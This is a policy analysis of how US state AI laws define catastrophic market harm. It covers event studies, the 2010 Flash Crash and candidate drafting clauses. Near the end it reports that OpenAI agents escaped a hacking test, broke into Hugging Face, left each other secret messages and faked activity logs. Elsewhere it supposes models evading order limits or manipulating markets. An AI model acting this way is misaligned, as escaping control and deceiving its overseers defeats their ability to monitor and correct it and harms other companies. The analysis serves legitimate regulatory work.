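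The crisis's net effect on deaths is even less certain. Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler estimated in 2014 that the recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in the European Union, Canada and the United States. In 2009, Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady of the World Bank used the effects of earlier downturns on poor families to project that the recession would lead to 30,000 to 50,000 extra infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa.

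Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found the opposite effect on total deaths in the United States. They compared areas where unemployment rose a lot with areas where it rose less, and concluded in 2024 that the recession reduced the death rate by about 2.3 per cent. Cleaner air was one important reason. That would mean around 55,000 fewer deaths a year, since some 2.4 million Americans died each year at the time. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because suicides are a small fraction of all deaths and a recession can affect rich and poor countries differently. Comparing areas also misses any effect that reached the whole country equally.

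A drafter therefore cannot rely on the casualty threshold to cover a financial crisis. Even a crisis as severe as the one in 2008 might not clearly meet it, and researchers would need years to find out. The property threshold is not much better, because the worst losses were in output and jobs, which are hard to describe as property.

### Event studies

The usual way to connect a fall in price with a piece of news is an event study, which compares a share's movement with what the wider market would predict. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick (2018), in *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, divide the method into five steps. Here they are for a false report about a company worth $40 billion:

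1. Choose the date, which is the day the report appeared.
2. Find the share's actual return, meaning its percentage change in price. It fell by 5 per cent.
3. Estimate the expected return. The market fell by 2 per cent, and this share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, so a fall of 2.4 per cent would have been normal.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The excess return is −2.6 per cent, or a loss of $1.04 billion.
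5. Test whether that is unusual for this share.

For the last step, experts generally assume that excess returns on ordinary days follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is 1.5 percentage points, 95 per cent of ordinary days fall within 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.94 points of zero. The 2.6-point fall is inside that range, so a court would usually find the evidence too weak, even though the best estimate of the loss is above $1 billion. The true effect could plausibly range from a gain of $0.1 billion to a loss of $2.2 billion.

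The same 2.6-point fall would be significant under a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the direction the investors allege. This test lowers the threshold to 1.645 × 1.5 = 2.47 points. Fisch and colleagues argue that experts in fraud cases should use it, and they question whether courts should demand 95 per cent confidence. A reporting law could reasonably accept weaker evidence than a court, since a mistaken report does far less harm than a mistaken judgment.

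The problem is worse for large companies. For a company worth $2 trillion whose shares are equally volatile, 2.94 per cent is $59 billion, so the method could not distinguish a $1 billion effect from ordinary trading. A loss of that size would stand out only at a company worth less than about $34 billion. Brav and Heaton's *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* (2015) criticises the method's use in court for its low statistical power, meaning a high chance of missing a real effect. With the figures above, if a lie lowered the price by 1.5 per cent, the usual test would detect the effect only about one time in six.

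Smaller losses can be detected over shorter periods, because prices normally move much less in three minutes than in a day. If each minute's movement is independent of the last, the normal range for three minutes is about an eleventh of the range for a full trading day. For the $2 trillion company, this reduces the smallest detectable loss from $59 billion to about $5 billion. This is why few people doubt that the hoax on the Associated Press's account caused the sudden market fall in 2013.

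When the Supreme Court heard a fraud case against the oil-services company Halliburton in 2014, Justice Alito asked how well event studies could distinguish a response to the facts from an irrational reaction, and a lawyer replied that they were very effective at this. Fisch and colleagues think the lawyer was wrong, because event studies show only that a price moved unusually, and a panic moves prices too. It is also hard to use them to separate the effects of two pieces of news that a company releases at once. And they can't detect a lie on the day it is told if it confirms what investors already believed, because the price doesn't move in response. If a model hid a bank's losses for a year, the price would fall only when the truth came out.

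The third step of an event study is the worst limitation for catastrophic risk, because it subtracts the wider market's movement. If a model causes every share to fall by 8 per cent, the whole fall counts as market movement and the excess return is about zero. So the method works best for harm to one medium-sized company and fails for a general crash.

### Who caused the Flash Crash

An event study would have been little use for explaining the market fall of 6 May 2010. No news explained it, the whole market fell together, and by the close the main indexes were down only about 3 per cent, according to the CFTC and SEC. The two agencies' staff had to work from trading records instead. They focused mostly on the mutual fund company's sale of futures contracts in an already nervous market.

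CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the fund sold the contracts, disputed this the next day. It said the fund accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in those contracts, and for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest. The fund made more than half its sales while prices were recovering. CME had an interest in defending its market, and a small share of sales does not rule out a large effect, because other trading programs may have reacted to the fund's selling. But the figures make it difficult to call the sale the only cause. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

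Five years later the government added Navinder Sarao to the list of causes. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that one of his programs kept $170 million to more than $200 million of fake sell orders in the market, between 20 and 29 per cent of all waiting sell orders. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. According to the court order, the imbalance contributed to a loss of willing buyers, which contributed to the crash "in conjunction with other market events".

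Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order for those contracts, to the millisecond, and concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao. His fake orders sat several price steps away from the current price so that nobody would accept them, and the researchers found that orders so far away had almost no effect on later prices. His program's orders were also gone by 2:40 p.m. in New York, a minute or two before the steepest fall began. Even if his trading did set off the crash, they concluded, nobody could have foreseen that it would. They could not rule out that some trading program had reacted to his orders.

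The same study found another possible cause. Reports of some trades began to arrive late just as the crash started, so traders may have seen out-of-date prices and stopped buying. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling those reports as late, and prices recovered almost at once. The labels may have restored confidence. But the delays might equally have been a symptom of frantic trading, and the recovery also followed the exchange's five-second halt. Aldrich and colleagues called this finding preliminary and explained that such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can rerun the day or inspect the private programs that were trading.

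The state laws set a lower standard than settling this dispute would require. A developer has to consider whether its model "materially contributed", and by most accounts the mutual fund company's program did. Sarao's did according to the court order, but not according to the study. A developer has only days to report, whereas the regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation and five years to charge Sarao, even with access to records that no AI developer would have.

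The laws cover only "foreseeable" risks, which adds another difficulty. A developer could argue, as was argued for Sarao, that nobody could have predicted that a particular trade would cause a crash on a particular afternoon. That argument has weakened since 2010 because people who build trading systems now know that a large automated sale in a thin market can start a crash, even though the exact trigger is still unpredictable.

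### Three cases

The laws' two causal phrases, "materially contribute" and "single incident", cause different problems in different kinds of accident. The cases below concern only those phrases and the size of the loss, not the conduct test, which most of them would fail.

**One agent's error.** A bank's AI agent mistakes millions for billions and starts selling $4 billion of a utility's bonds instead of $4 million. Staff stop it after it has sold $2 billion at an average discount of 5 per cent. The bank loses $100 million, and the bonds' other owners have paper losses of $1.5 billion. The agent's logs show the mistaken order, and prices began to fall seconds later. The bank was also careless in not limiting order size, but the model's contribution is still material. This is plainly one incident, and the only hard question is whether to count the other owners' paper losses.

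In a hypothetical case, fifty firms use the same model, which misreads an inflation report one morning and advises all of them to sell. They do, the market crashes, and each firm loses $30 million in cash, for a total of $1.5 billion. No single firm caused the crash, because the other forty-nine would have caused it anyway. But the model caused it if the firms would have acted differently with other models.

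Investigators can test this more directly than they could test a human panic. They can give the same report to the model again and to several other models. Suppose prices fell by 5 per cent, and the tests suggest that they would have fallen by 3 per cent if the firms had used a mixture of models. The shared model then accounts for about 2 percentage points of the fall. This estimate is only approximate, because firms add their own instructions and private data, and the developer may have replaced that version of the model before the investigation begins.

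Counting incidents is harder here. A crash on one morning is probably a single incident. But the flaw might show up only when each firm reaches its own month-end, on different days over three weeks. The developer could then claim fifty incidents of $30 million each. The 30-day rule that Gomez and colleagues proposed would count them as one.

**Several models reacting to each other.** Models A, B and C come from different developers and trade for different firms. A sells some shares for an ordinary reason. B takes the falling price as a sign of bad news and sells as well. C, which normally buys when others sell, withdraws because prices are moving strangely. Suppose someone could find out how far the price would have fallen with each combination:

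| Models trading | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| A alone | 1% |
| B alone, C alone, or B and C together | None |
| A and B | 3% |
| A and C | 2% |
| A, B and C | 8% |

The market would not have fallen without A, so A appears responsible for all 8 points. It would have fallen 2 per cent without B and 3 per cent without C, so B appears responsible for 6 points and C for 5. These add up to 19 points for a fall of 8. Economists can divide the loss consistently with a formula called the Shapley value, which averages what each model adds over every order in which the three could join the market. It gives A about 3.8 points, B about 2.3 and C about 1.8. But calculating these shares requires the figures from every row of the table, and only the last row happened.

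This crash is clearly a single incident, yet all three developers could say that their model behaved reasonably and the others caused the harm. Or all three could report the full loss, since the laws set no minimum share. Three reports of the same loss would be close to ideal for an office collecting them, because each developer knows something about the crash that the others do not, though holding each developer liable for the whole crash would be a serious problem for a court awarding compensation. The greater danger is that a developer reports nothing. A's developer may see only an ordinary sale and never learn that its model was involved in the crash. Exchanges and market regulators hold the records that would show the connection.

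### Whether a rough figure is good enough

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that developers had not justified thresholds of this kind, such as why the line should be at hundreds of billions of dollars and not hundreds of millions. A company could exploit that by arguing for a higher figure to avoid stricter rules. Kasirzadeh also criticised developers' definitions for considering one model at a time, although several models that are each safe enough might together cause a catastrophe, and for overlooking indirect causes, where AI plays an important part in a disaster without being its immediate source.

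She mainly criticized the first version of Anthropic's policy, which counted only harm that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. The fifty-firm crash might have met that test, but B's and C's contributions probably would not have, because they only made A's crash worse. The phrase "materially contribute" resolves much of her complaint about indirect causes. It helps less with combined causes, since each developer still has to assess its own models and may know nothing about the others.

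Her objection to unexplained numbers is fair, but it isn't enough reason to reject them. Nobody can prove that 30 miles an hour is the right speed limit for a street, and the police can still enforce it because drivers know the limit and a camera can measure their speed. The official value of a life also partly justifies the $1 billion threshold after the fact, since it makes the figure roughly comparable to 50 deaths.

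Koessler and colleagues add a reason for setting a risk threshold in advance. A company that waits until it has estimated a risk will be tempted to decide that the result is acceptable. But a threshold also gives the company a motive to underestimate the risk, so they want regulators to check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also think that thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them while estimates remain unreliable. For example, they suggest requiring a company that crosses a threshold to notify its regulator. A reporting law does roughly this, so it can use a cruder number than a law that bans a model or makes its developer pay.

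Other industries avoid a single hard cutoff by setting two thresholds. British nuclear regulators treat risks above the upper threshold as unacceptable, and require operators to reduce risks between the two thresholds as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI law could use a similar middle band for losses that a developer cannot yet measure well, and require a brief early notice instead of a full report.

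A rough threshold can still work when an early estimate of stolen money or lost output is wrong by a factor of two or three, but not when people disagree about what they are measuring. In the case of the false product ban, one official could correctly calculate a loss of $4 billion and another a loss of $2 million because they were measuring different things.

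## Choosing the wording and testing it on cases

A drafter can deal with market losses in at least six ways. The sample clauses below would go into the harm test of the state laws, and their figures are only illustrations. Each clause keeps the existing conduct test, which requires that a model helped with a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight. Only the clause on wrongful conduct adds market manipulation to that list.

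The drafter also has to decide where the clause goes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must plan and test for, and a separate list sets out the "critical safety incidents" they must report. A drafter could add a kind of market harm only to the list of incidents, so that developers would have to report it but not plan or test for it in advance. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue for this kind of split in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think a law that requires only brief reports can cover a wide range of harms, and that heavier duties suit narrow categories.

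### Exclude only falls in equity value

> "Property" means tangible or intangible property. A fall in the value of equity is not damage to or loss of property.

This is essentially the present law. Large developers already work under it in three states, so keeping it adds no new burden for them. It counts the theft of digital currency, and another California law supports that reading. Bloomberg Tax's *California Provides for Escheating of Digital Financial Assets* (2025) reports that the state now treats digital financial assets as intangible property under its unclaimed property rules. That law doesn't bind a court interpreting SB 53, but it makes it harder to argue that stolen digital currency is not property.

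The high threshold also limits false alarms. In July 2025, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote approvingly that such a threshold would cover "only the most dire situations".

The objection is that the clause treats similar investors differently, because it excludes a shareholder's loss but may count a bondholder's. A small change would settle the question everywhere: "A fall in the market price of an asset, or a payment that someone owes because of such a fall, is not damage to or loss of property." This would exclude price losses on bonds and futures as well as shares, but still count stolen assets. A defender of the current clause could reply that the question has not yet come up in practice and that New York's oversight office could settle it by rule, but such a rule would not settle it elsewhere.

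### Exclude all pure economic loss

> Financial loss counts only to the extent that it results from bodily injury to the person who bears it, or from damage to or theft of that person's property.

This clause draws the same line as tort law. Judges such as Cuéllar defend that line for deciding who gets compensation, but none of the state AI laws uses it for reporting. Its advantage is speed, because a developer with 72 hours to report can usually find out whose property the model damaged or stole, and can ignore everyone else.

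The word "theft" is essential. If the drafter wrote "physical damage" instead, as insurers do, a model could steal any amount of cryptocurrency without meeting the harm test.

The clause would leave out most of the cost of an outage like CrowdStrike's, since the airlines and hospitals that lost income didn't own any of the failed software. A supporter could answer that officials don't need an AI developer to tell them that payments have stopped. But they may need one to tell them why. The operator of a payment system might take weeks to learn that a model had attacked it, while the developer might find the attack in its logs on the first day.

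### Count money lost through wrongful conduct

> The harm includes more than $1 billion in money or other assets that a model takes by theft, extortion or cyberattack, or that people lose by trading at a price the model has manipulated. A model manipulates a price if it does something to move the price that would be criminal market manipulation if a human did it. Losses from one scheme count together.

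The conduct test would list market manipulation next to theft and extortion. New York's first version of the RAISE Act came close to doing this, and California's July 2025 draft already added up the losses from a whole scheme. The clause counts only losses of money taken by force or deceit, so the losses of a company ruined by a competitor's good product would not qualify, however far its shares fell.

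The clause requires a developer to foresee the model's conduct and the scale of the loss. A developer can test whether a model told to make money will forge an announcement and post it, and can roughly estimate the sums involved from past hoaxes. Developers might object that they cannot foresee how investors will react to a forged announcement, but the clause does not require them to predict the exact movement of a share price.

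A more serious objection comes from the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Assembly committee, the group advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology. People have spread false rumours to move prices for centuries. Attacks on banks and clearing houses have a stronger claim to being a marginal risk. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) quotes the ESRB as saying that frontier models give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term. Supporters of the manipulation clause could reply that one model might run hundreds of schemes at once, which no person spreading rumours can do. That is plausible, but nobody has yet documented a case.

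### Count failures of market functions

> Instead of the $1 billion test, the harm includes a failure that stops trading on a national securities exchange, or stops clearing or payments at Fedwire or a designated financial market utility, for at least one full business day. A trading halt that an exchange's rules require after a price movement is not a failure.

With this wording, a developer can apply the definition by measuring time, without estimating a monetary value. The wording also avoids the incentive to conceal an attack that counting share-price losses would create.

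The Future of Life Institute and the EU's AI Act both count disruption of critical infrastructure, but the institute's bill requires only that the disruption be "significant" and gives no measure of significance. Naming the institutions and specifying how long they must fail solves this problem. American regulators designated eight financial market utilities as systemically important in 2012, including the main clearing houses for shares and options. The list leaves out exchanges and Fedwire, a large payment system that the Federal Reserve runs itself, so the clause has to name both.

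Any fixed period is an arbitrary cut-off, and a failure would not count if the operator recovered just before the end of the day. A shorter period would bring in more ordinary failures. In late 2026 a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours and a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. The clause would count either outage only if that outage stopped one of the named institutions from doing its work.

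The clause would also miss a crash in a market that keeps working. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading continued almost throughout. A supporter of the clause could accept that omission because prices mostly recovered within the hour, but a crash that bankrupts lenders while every exchange stays open would be harder to leave out.

### Count all economic damage above a higher figure

> The harm includes more than $100 billion in economic damage of any kind, including lost income and falls in the market value of assets.

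OpenAI's preparedness policy and the survey of 272 experts both use figures of about this size. The clause is attractive because it includes lost output and lost wages, which the word "property" leaves out, and because it settles which kinds of loss count.

The $100 billion threshold is meant to exclude trivial events, but it is too low because it equals only about 0.13 per cent of the value of listed American companies. To exclude a day on which the market falls by 2 per cent, the threshold would have to be about $1.6 trillion, which almost no theft or outage would ever reach. A drafter could make the clause much more sensible by keeping the $100 billion threshold and leaving out paper losses, though somebody would still have to estimate the lost output.

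If the drafter also dropped the conduct test, a developer would have to plan for the losses of every company that a good product might outcompete.

Even a well-measured figure of this size would be a poor trigger for incident reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers report only mass casualties or enormous damage, the government learns little it didn't already know. They were criticising the existing threshold, and this figure is a hundred times higher. It makes more sense as a guide to planning, which is how OpenAI uses its own figure.

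### Leave market harm to financial regulators

> A loss that results from a change in market prices, or from an interruption to trading, clearing or payments, is not damage to or loss of property. The office that receives an incident report about a financial firm must send the report to that firm's regulator within two business days.

Financial regulators have the trading records, staff and legal powers to investigate a market disruption, which California's emergency-services office lacks. The second sentence of the clause would not be a large change, because California law already allows the emergency office and the attorney general to pass incident reports to the federal government or suitable state agencies, though it does not require them to.

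The case for this option depends on whether financial rules already cover the problem. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends the trading day. Neither 15-minute halt applies in the last 35 minutes of trading. Trading last stopped under these rules in March 2020, on four days. Individual shares have their own limits. If a share's price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A pause gives people time to check whether a report is false, but the rules apply to exchanges and traders and don't require AI developers to do anything.

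Regulation SCI, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2014, covers the computer systems that run securities markets. It applies to exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues. An exchange is responsible even for systems it buys from outside suppliers. These organizations must notify the SEC immediately when an important system fails or someone breaks in, and follow up in writing within 24 hours. Their backup plans must aim to restore the most critical systems within two hours. Minor events go into a quarterly summary, which is a useful model for a drafter worried about false alarms. The SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers in 2023, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

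The EU's DORA goes further in covering technology suppliers. It binds only the types of financial firm it names, but supervisors can also designate a technology supplier as critical, according to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*. They can then inspect the supplier and require a plan to fix problems. If the supplier persistently fails to comply, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the service. Supervisors began choosing these suppliers from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists criteria that include how much damage a large failure would do and how many important firms depend on the supplier.

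The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It included no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters in December 2026 that AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future, and Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected one to be listed "sooner rather than later".

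Until then, DORA affects AI developers mostly through their customers' contracts. A bank must require its technology suppliers to notify it of incidents, accept audits and cooperate with regulators. If the service supports an important function, the supplier must also take part in tests in which specialists imitate real attackers. EU supervisors issued a statement on frontier AI in July 2026, but it put no new legal duties on developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. Supervisors have otherwise put pressure on banks. In the same month, Claudia Buch of the European Central Bank gave 110 of them until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks, PYMNTS reported.

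These rules can therefore cover a developer as a supplier, but not as the source of an attack. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into an American clearing house that has no contract with the model's developer. The clearing house must report the break-in to the SEC, but the developer has no duty under Regulation SCI or DORA to tell anyone. The ban on market manipulation applies to everyone, but it generally requires intent, and the developer had none. Anyone who wants to leave the matter to financial regulators would have to fill this gap, either with a new federal duty or by keeping a reporting duty in the AI law.

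### Results on six cases

Four of the six test cases are hypothetical or need some added facts:

- In the trading error, a bank's supervised agent sells $2 billion of bonds by mistake. The bank loses $100 million, and other owners' bonds lose $1.5 billion in value.
- In the theft, an unsupervised model takes $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from an exchange.
- In the outage, an unsupervised model's cyberattack stops a designated clearing house for two business days. Restoring its records costs $200 million, and other firms lose $3 billion in income.
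- In the false report, an unsupervised model posts a lie about a company from a hacked news account. The company's shares lose $4 billion in value and recover the next day, and people who sold lose $30 million.

The other two are the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In the table, "No: harm" means the case fails only the harm test, and "No: both" means it fails both the harm test and the conduct test.

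| Case | Exclude equity only | Exclude pure economic loss | Wrongful conduct | Market functions | Economic damage above $100 billion | Leave to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek sell-off | No: both | No: both | No: both | No: both | No: conduct | No: both |
| Trading error | No: conduct; harm unclear | No: both | No: both | No: both | No: both | No: both |
| Theft of cryptocurrency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: harm | No: harm | Yes |
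| Clearing-house outage | Probably no: harm | No: harm | No: harm | Yes | No: harm | No: harm |
| False news report | No: harm | No: harm | No: harm | No: harm | No: harm | No: harm |
| Hugging Face break-in | No: harm | No: harm | No: harm | No: harm | No: harm | No: harm |

Only five of the 36 answers are yes, and none of them fall under the clause that counts the most kinds of loss, economic damage above $100 billion. The DeepSeek sell-off is the only case that meets that clause's harm test, but nobody did anything wrong in it.

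DeepSeek's model would also fall outside the state laws, whatever losses it caused, because too little computation went into training it. Training its underlying model took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of text. That is about a thirtieth of what the laws require for a frontier model, so a model can evidently shake a market without being large enough for the laws to cover it.

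Only the market-functions clause counts the outage, but it misses the theft, because the specimen replaces the dollar test and a robbed exchange may keep trading. A drafter who wants to count both has to keep the property test and add the functions clause to it. Reuters reports a theft on this scale in October 2026, when the cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.3 billion.

More surprisingly, the wrongful-conduct clause doesn't count the false news report, although the clause is meant to address manipulation. The $4 billion fall was almost entirely a paper loss, and sellers lost only $30 million because of the model's false report. A $1 billion threshold suits falls in market value and outright theft, but it is far too high for the losses people usually suffer by trading on false information. A $25 million threshold would count this case, but it would also count many ordinary frauds, which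 is acceptable in a list of incidents to report but not in a definition of catastrophe.

Four of the clauses give the same six answers, so telling them apart requires changing the facts. If the bank's agent had disabled a limit on its own orders before selling, it would have evaded control and met the conduct test. The present law might then count the $1.5 billion fall in bond prices, depending on how a court read "property", but the other clauses still would not. In another case, a model might persuade investors to pay $1.2 billion for worthless shares. The wrongful-conduct clause would count their loss if the scheme was criminal manipulation, while the present law would count it only if a court considered the scheme theft by false pretense.

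### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July 2026 and were active inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity tests. Their conduct looks like both a cyberattack and an evasion of control, but they injured nobody, and nothing suggests a loss near $1 billion.

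The harm test did not entirely settle whether OpenAI had to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four entries on California's list of critical safety incidents require actual harm. The other requires that a model used deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and that the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

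In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted there had been deception, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Mission Local reported that an independent investigation later found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, so the condition about tests is probably met too. The last condition is the hardest to judge. Agents able to break out and attack a real company arguably demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, but Arnold and Llerena say that a break-in with so little damage is a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

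The state took the narrower view at the hearing on 10 August, before the investigators published their findings. A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

California's earlier draft would probably have required a report. The July 2025 text in the Assembly committee's analysis included the entry on deception but not its condition about catastrophic risk. It also covered any loss of control that damaged rights in money or property, however small the damage, so Hugging Face's cleanup costs might have been enough.

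For financial markets, the break-in shows a weakness that all six clauses share. Suppose the agents had spent those two and a half days inside a clearing house, copying files without stopping any payments. No harm test in the table would be met, however it defined loss, and yet a financial regulator would badly want to know. To get that warning, a drafter needs a reporting trigger that does not depend on harm:

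> A developer must report any incident in which its model gains access, without the owner's permission, to the systems of a bank, exchange, clearing house or payment system.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for all industries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal has no dollar figure, but it would not by itself require a report.

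Such a trigger should not produce more reports than an office can handle. As a rough guide to the number, California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested that claim, and the figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Even 80 short reports would not overwhelm an office, and only some would involve a financial firm. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If so, reports from all of them would show which failures recur.

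Early reports will sometimes be wrong. SB 53 already lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, and exempts reports from the state's public-records law, so a mistaken report need not alarm investors. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a simple notice first and a full account once the developer has dealt with the incident. They would also let agencies demand details, since current law requires little more than a date and a short description.

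### Common drafting errors

Most errors in these definitions become visible only when someone applies the text to a case. These are the ones to check for:

- A term survives from an earlier draft. The Future of Life Institute's bill defines "frontier AI model" but makes developers who release model weights liable for a "high-capability AI model", which it never defines. The error shows when a reader looks up the term and finds nothing, and a developer could use it to dispute liability.
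- Two copies of a definition differ. In the part of SB 53 on safety plans and reports, stolen model weights are a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. In the whistleblower part, damage to or loss of property is also enough. An employee and a lawyer at the same company could then disagree about whether an incident had occurred, and both be right.
- An adjective stands in for a measurement. Two people who apply "significant disruption" to a three-hour payment outage will often give different answers.
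- An exclusion is narrower than the reason for it. The drafters presumably did not want price movements to create catastrophes, yet they named only equity. The error shows when one fall in prices gives opposite results for a company's shares and its bonds.
- The text gives no date for valuing the loss. A model steals $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, the theft frightens the market, and the coins lose 35 per cent of their price within a week. They are now worth $975 million, and the developer can argue that the incident no longer qualifies.
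- The clause counts a safety measure as a harm. If a functions clause has no exception for trading halts, an exchange that stops trading to calm a panic may turn a bad day into a reportable catastrophe.
- The duty to report depends on a conclusion that only an investigation could reach. The condition about "materially increased catastrophic risk" has this flaw. It shows when a developer finishes its analysis after the reporting deadline has passed.
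- The drafter rewrites the harm test when the conduct test is the obstacle. Running the same cases before and after the amendment exposes this at once, because the answers don't change.
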